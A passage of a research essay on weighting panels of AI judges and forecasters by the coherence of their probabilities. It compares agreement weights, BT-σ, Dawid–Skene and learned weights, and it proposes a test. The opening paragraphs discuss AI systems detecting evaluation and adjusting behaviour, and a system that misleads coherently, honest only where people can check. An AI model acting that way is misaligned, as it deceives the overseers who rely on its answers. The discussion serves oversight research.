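Questions about invented things are easy to add and useful, because a judge should be uncertain about many of them. Dragonevskiy measured confidence on a scale where a probability of 50% counts as 0 and complete certainty as 1. SmolLM3-3B was 0.34 to 0.48 more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as it should be. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 almost everywhere and had almost no measured incoherence. Its coherence therefore came at least partly from being certain about nearly everything, which a coherence score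 alone couldn't show.

The mixed-in questions work only if the system treats them like the others. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Pres and colleagues concede that strong consistency training might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it anticipate oversight. But they add that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately might report an intention to deceive.

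Another difficulty arises when nobody can check the answer to any question of the kind that matters. Checking a system's answers about last month's elections gives some evidence of its honesty about the elections of 2036, but a system could be honest about last month's elections and not about those in 2036. The reporters in the vault example behave this way, agreeing wherever people know the answer.

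The main objection to the defence is that a system needs a sound model of the world to mislead coherently. A system that can calculate P(X) = 0.26 from the correct probabilities can do the same calculation with P(H) = 1 and get 0.8. Any good forecaster can work out what would follow if something were true, because answering conditional questions requires this.

Potash's results suggest that current systems are about as good at answering from a supposition, such as that a newspaper was careful, as at answering directly. When the records gave every number, the average error in log-odds was 0.07 for answers from a supposition and 0.09 for direct answers. When the records gave the evidence only in words, the errors were 0.63 and 0.69. The systems were answering honest questions about suppositions, so the results show an ability but don't measure any tendency to deceive.

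Staying coherent is therefore probably a bigger obstacle for weak systems than for strong ones, which are also the hardest for people to check. Both the defence and this reply to it rest mostly on argument. In the closest experiments, Burns and colleagues prompted models to give wrong answers, and Africa and Mani trained models to have faults. Neither group tested whether a misreporting system could keep its probabilities coherent over many linked questions in separate sessions.

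## How should coherence be used to weight a panel of AI judges?

On present evidence, coherence should change the weights in an AI panel only slightly, and mainly when there are no resolved questions from which to learn better weights. As of early December 2026, no published trial seems to have pooled AI forecasts or verdicts using weights based on incoherence scores. Hess and Levine propose merging experts' forecasts using each expert's internal coherence, but their proposal is mathematical. The case for coherence weighting in AI panels rests on the human experiments, the link between coherence and accuracy across AI systems, and one closely related method.

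### The nearest relative

That relative is BT-σ, which Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested on panels of AI judges that compare texts, such as 16 machine-written summaries of the same news article. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each text has a hidden score, s, and the chance that a judge prefers text i to text j depends on the difference between their scores. BT-σ divides that difference by a number, σₖ, that belongs to judge k:

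P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ) / σₖ))

If one text scores 2 points more than another, a judge with σ = 1 prefers it with probability 0.88, and a judge with σ = 4 prefers it with probability 0.62. Without using human labels, the method finds the scores and values of σ that together best fit all the judges' answers. Each judge's influence on the final ranking is then proportional to 1/σ.

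Before fitting the model, the researchers average each judge's answers over the two orders of presentation. If a judge gives X a 0.7 chance of being better when X comes first, and gives Y a 0.5 chance when Y comes first (which leaves 0.5 for X), X's average is 0.6. This is the least-squares correction, meaning it makes the two probabilities sum to 1 with the smallest total squared change.

BT-σ consistently beat plain averaging, and a judge's σ correlated strongly with how often its preferences formed cycles. So label-free weights that correlate with coherence can improve an AI panel. But σ also measures how well a judge agrees with the shared ranking. A judge with perfectly consistent preferences opposite to everyone else's would get almost no weight under BT-σ but full weight under coherence weighting. The gain may therefore come from agreement rather than coherence.

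### A procedure

Someone who wants to try coherence weights on AI forecasts could proceed as follows.

1. Write linked questions that no constant answer can pass. For two events A and B, ask for the probabilities of A, "A and B", "A but not B", "B but not A" and "neither". The second and third must add up to the first, and the only constant answer that manages this is 0. The last four must add up to 1, which rules out 0. All five are plain events, so repair can't increase the total squared error, a guarantee that conditional questions would remove.

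2. Check the questions. A badly written one makes a coherent judge look incoherent. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write linked questions and a second AI check them. The checker rejected only 1 of 1,581 negations but 35 of 404 sets of alternatives. The researchers then read 50 approved examples of each type and found no mistakes, which still allows an error rate of up to about 6% per type.

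3. Ask each question in a separate session. This stops the system from fitting its numbers to one another. Ask for several decimal places too, to limit rounding error.

4. Ask each question in about three wordings and average the answers. Otherwise the score partly measures how sensitive a system is to phrasing, which is a different fault.

5. Compute ι and repair the answers. Every judge must answer the same questions, or the scores aren't comparable. Collins and colleagues treated scores of 0.01 or less as zero in their turtle puzzle, because rounding alone could produce them.

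6. Weight mildly, with the exponential function and a β of about 10 or less. At β = 10, a judge loses half its weight when ι reaches 0.07. The linear function would discard one judge in a panel of three however small the gap.

7. Mix in questions with known answers, preferably about events too recent for the systems to have met in training. They can expose a judge that is coherent and wrong. A judge that is 90% sure of each answer should get about 27 of 30 right. If it is well calibrated, the chance that it gets 20 or fewer is about 1 in 2,000. Zhang and colleagues similarly advise using a small labelled sample to estimate how many errors a consistency check will miss, before relying on the check in a new field.

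When Yuan and colleagues applied repair alone to the GPT-5.1 forecaster, the Brier score fell by a modest 2.8%. Averaging ten separate runs of the same forecaster, without any linked questions, cut the score by 6.6%. Their trained method cut it by 9.3%. In that method, a small model reads the forecaster's written reasoning on all the linked questions, then revises the probabilities.

The reasoning matters because you can't tell from the numbers alone which answer to trust. Without the written reasoning, the trained method's gain shrank to 2.7%, about the same as simple repair. Asking an untrained AI system to reconcile the forecasts made them perfectly coherent but worsened their Brier score by 4%.

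### Why an AI panel is not a crowd

The human experiments drew groups from dozens or thousands of people who had learned about the world separately. An AI panel usually has between three and ten members, and asking one of them again doesn't add a judge. Its members have learned from overlapping text by similar methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share.

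The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. If k judges have errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, the panel is worth only this many independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges when their correlation φ is 0, and as one when φ is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/φ, so a correlation of 0.39 would limit a panel of any size to about 2.6 independent judges.

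*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The average φ was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were equivalent to 2.0.

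All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. (Kohli identified the best judges from the same labels, so luck probably flatters them a little.)

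These figures may overstate the problem for questions with firm answers. The items came from a collection built to study human disagreement, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings that the judges share. But the effective number of judges was also 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. The effective number of human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sentence datasets, so people are not fully independent either, though they are more independent than the AI judges.

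The financial study also found shared errors. Kohli cites a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

Correlated errors are a particular danger for coherence weighting because they don't affect ι. Each judge's ι is calculated only from that judge's own answers, so it can't be used to detect when two judges make such similar errors that they effectively act as a single judge.

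### When weighting makes the panel worse

Coherence weighting can make a panel less accurate when coherent judges share a mistake. Suppose a panel contains Judge P, which gave A a probability of 0.9, a copy of P, and Judge Q, whose repaired answer is 0.4. A is false. The copy could be a second version of the same model or a rival that learned the same mistake. P and its copy are coherent and keep full weight. Q has an incoherence score of 0.14, so at β = 10 its weight is 0.24. The pooled probability is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.4) / 2.24, or 0.85, compared with 0.73 under equal weights.

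| Panel | Weights | Pooled P(A) | Squared error if A is false | Squared error if A is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, copy of P, Q | Equal | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| P, copy of P, Q | Coherence | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| P, Q | Equal | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| P, Q | Coherence | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The copy and the weights both push the panel toward P's answer, so removing the copy undoes only part of the added error. The same push would help if A were true. Over many questions like this one, the coherence-weighted panel of three beats the equal-weighted one only if events like A happen more than 79% of the time, the midpoint between 0.73 and 0.85.

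An organiser can at least avoid counting copies twice by including one system per developer or by averaging each developer's systems before weighting. This doesn't help when systems from different developers share a mistake, as Kohli's seven families did.

### Weights from agreement

Agreement between judges can also be used to set weights without labels. The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It starts by treating the majority answer to each item as correct and estimating how often each judge makes each kind of error. It then re-estimates the probable answer to each item, giving more weight to judges with low error rates, and alternates between estimating error rates and answers until the results stop changing.

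The method assumes that judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. That assumption fails for P, its copy and Q. P and its copy form the majority on every yes-or-no question, so the method would estimate that they are never wrong and that Q is wrong whenever it disagrees with them. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panels and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

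*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) weights each judge in proportion to its average agreement with a panel of judges from different developers. In this framework, AI models write a new test for a given task, answer it and grade one another.

The framework's best-known result is a rank correlation of 0.86 between the panel's scores and the correctness of 573 answers to science questions. This is weak evidence for panels, because GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave identical grades on every item. Each judge alone had the same correlation, and no weighting could have changed it.

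Apartsin and Aperstein ran a harder test on 900 answers to summarization and coding tasks, correlating judges' scores with automatic measures of each answer's similarity to a reference answer. These are rough measures of quality, so all the correlations were low. Single judges ranged from −0.04 to 0.31. The plain average of four judges reached 0.238, weighting the judges by agreement raised it to 0.246, and Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 0.178. The best single judge beat every panel, but which judge was best changed with the task, and identifying it requires labels.

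The benefit was larger when the goal was to rank 13 models by their accuracy on science questions. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.88 for the plain average, 0.92 when judges were weighted by agreement, and 0.95 when questions on which the models' scores differed also got more weight. Weighting only the questions gave 0.94, so most of the gain came from the question weights.

Agreement weights are best at removing broken judges. Apartsin and Aperstein added three broken judges to the panel of four. One gave random scores, one always gave the same score, and one gave low scores to good answers. The plain average's correlation fell from 0.238 to 0.126, but agreement weights brought it back to 0.228 by giving the broken judges almost no weight. Coherence weighting might well have rewarded the last two, because constant or reversed answers can be coherent.

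But weighting judges by agreement fails when bad judges share an error and outnumber the good ones. With five such judges against four competent ones, the bad group received all the weight and the ranking was reversed. Agreement is safest for filtering out odd judges in a varied panel, and most dangerous when most systems make the same mistake.

### Weights from known answers

The strongest evidence is for weights learned from resolved questions. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions. Within each group, they paired forecasters that were less accurate than the group's best, which gave 1,121 pairs. They fitted weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

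The fitted average matched or beat the group's best forecaster for 28% of the pairs, compared with 6% for the plain average. It was at least as accurate as both of its members for 96% of the pairs, compared with 66% for the plain average. Larger panels added little. Of the 16 groups, 11 had at least one successful combination with two members, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

Two details probably make the fitted weights look better than they should. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can also correct forecasts that are generally too high or too low, which no incoherence score could do. The researchers also split the material at random, so parts of one compound question could end up in both halves. Each group supplied at least 500 forecasts for the fitting, more than many organisers will have.

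Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used fewer labels. Fifteen AI systems estimated the probabilities of prediction-market events without searching the web. Douven fitted weights on 160 resolved questions, then tested them on 94 questions that resolved after every system's training data ended. The fitted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average.

That is a large gain from a very poor starting point, since always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The fitted version was better on only 46 of the 94 questions, so a few large improvements account for the difference.

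The fitted weights had almost no correlation with the systems' accuracy ranking (−0.08) and a correlation of 0.48 with how independent each system's errors were. With 15 systems, a correlation would have to be about 0.52 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative.

Negative weights make sense when errors are highly correlated. Suppose one forecaster's typical error is 1, another's is 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are then 1.29 and −0.29, because the second forecaster's answers are most useful for estimating and subtracting the error both share. If the errors were uncorrelated, the best weights would be 0.59 and 0.41. The right weights therefore depend on how the judges' errors relate to one another, which an incoherence score doesn't measure.

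| Method | What it needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | Nothing | The baseline |
| Coherence weights | Linked questions, asked separately | No trial on an AI panel |
| Agreement weights | Several judges with independent errors | Correlation of 0.246, against 0.238 for equal weights (Apartsin and Aperstein) |
| Dawid and Skene's method | The same, and many items | Correlation of 0.178, against 0.238 (Apartsin and Aperstein) |
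| BT-σ | Judges' probabilities for many pairs of texts | Consistently better than averaging (Qian and colleagues) |
| Weights from known answers | Perhaps 160 to 500 resolved questions of the same kind | Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 (Douven); matched a stronger system for 28% of pairs, against 6% (Peng and colleagues) |

The results suggest an order of preference among the methods, but they come from different tasks and so can't establish a ranking. An organiser with a few hundred resolved questions should use them to learn the weights. An organiser with no resolved questions should use judges from different developers, repair their answers, remove obviously broken judges and keep the weights close to equal, optionally with mild coherence weighting.

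### An experiment that would settle the matter

An inexpensive experiment could test how well coherence weights work. It needs eight to ten systems from different developers, with past Brier scores within about 5% of one another. If the panel included weak systems, the weights could succeed just by excluding them, which ordinary benchmarks can already do.

The past scores must come from questions that resolved after the systems' training ended. When Douven switched to such questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth of the 15 systems, and the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.53. The test questions should still be open when the systems answer them. ForecastBench regularly publishes new questions, and Yuan and colleagues collected 1,587 test questions from releases spanning two months.

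The organisers should publish the linked questions, the weighting function and β before any question resolves. This would prevent anyone from picking the best setting afterwards, which is how the best figures for human judges were obtained.

Every method should also get the same number of queries, because averaging ten runs helped GPT-5.1 more than twice as much as repair did. Five linked questions in three wordings take 15 queries per system, so the equal-weights baseline should use 15 answers to the original question from each system. The other baselines would be equal weights on the repaired answers, agreement weights, Dawid and Skene's method, weights learned from 50, 150 and 500 resolved questions, and the single system with the best record.

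A useful control is to randomly shuffle the coherence weights among the judges many times. If the real weights do no better than the shuffled ones, coherence isn't identifying the better judges. The organisers could also add a judge that is coherent but wrong, like the system in the pump example, to measure how much it harms the results under each method.

The experiment would need roughly 500 independent questions to detect an average gain of 0.005, about 3% of GPT-5.1's Brier score. This assumes that two pooled forecasts typically differ by five percentage points, which makes their squared errors on a single question typically differ by about 0.04. Questions about the same election or the same share price aren't independent, so the real number would be higher.

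To show that the human result carries over, coherence weights would have to beat equal weights on the repaired answers. To be worth using, they would also have to beat the plain average of 15 answers per system. Comparing them with learned weights would show how many resolved questions it takes before coherence stops being useful. Coherence weighting is most attractive for questions that won't resolve for years, so the organisers should report results separately for questions that resolve within a week, a month and six months, to see whether any advantage grows or shrinks as the time to resolution increases.
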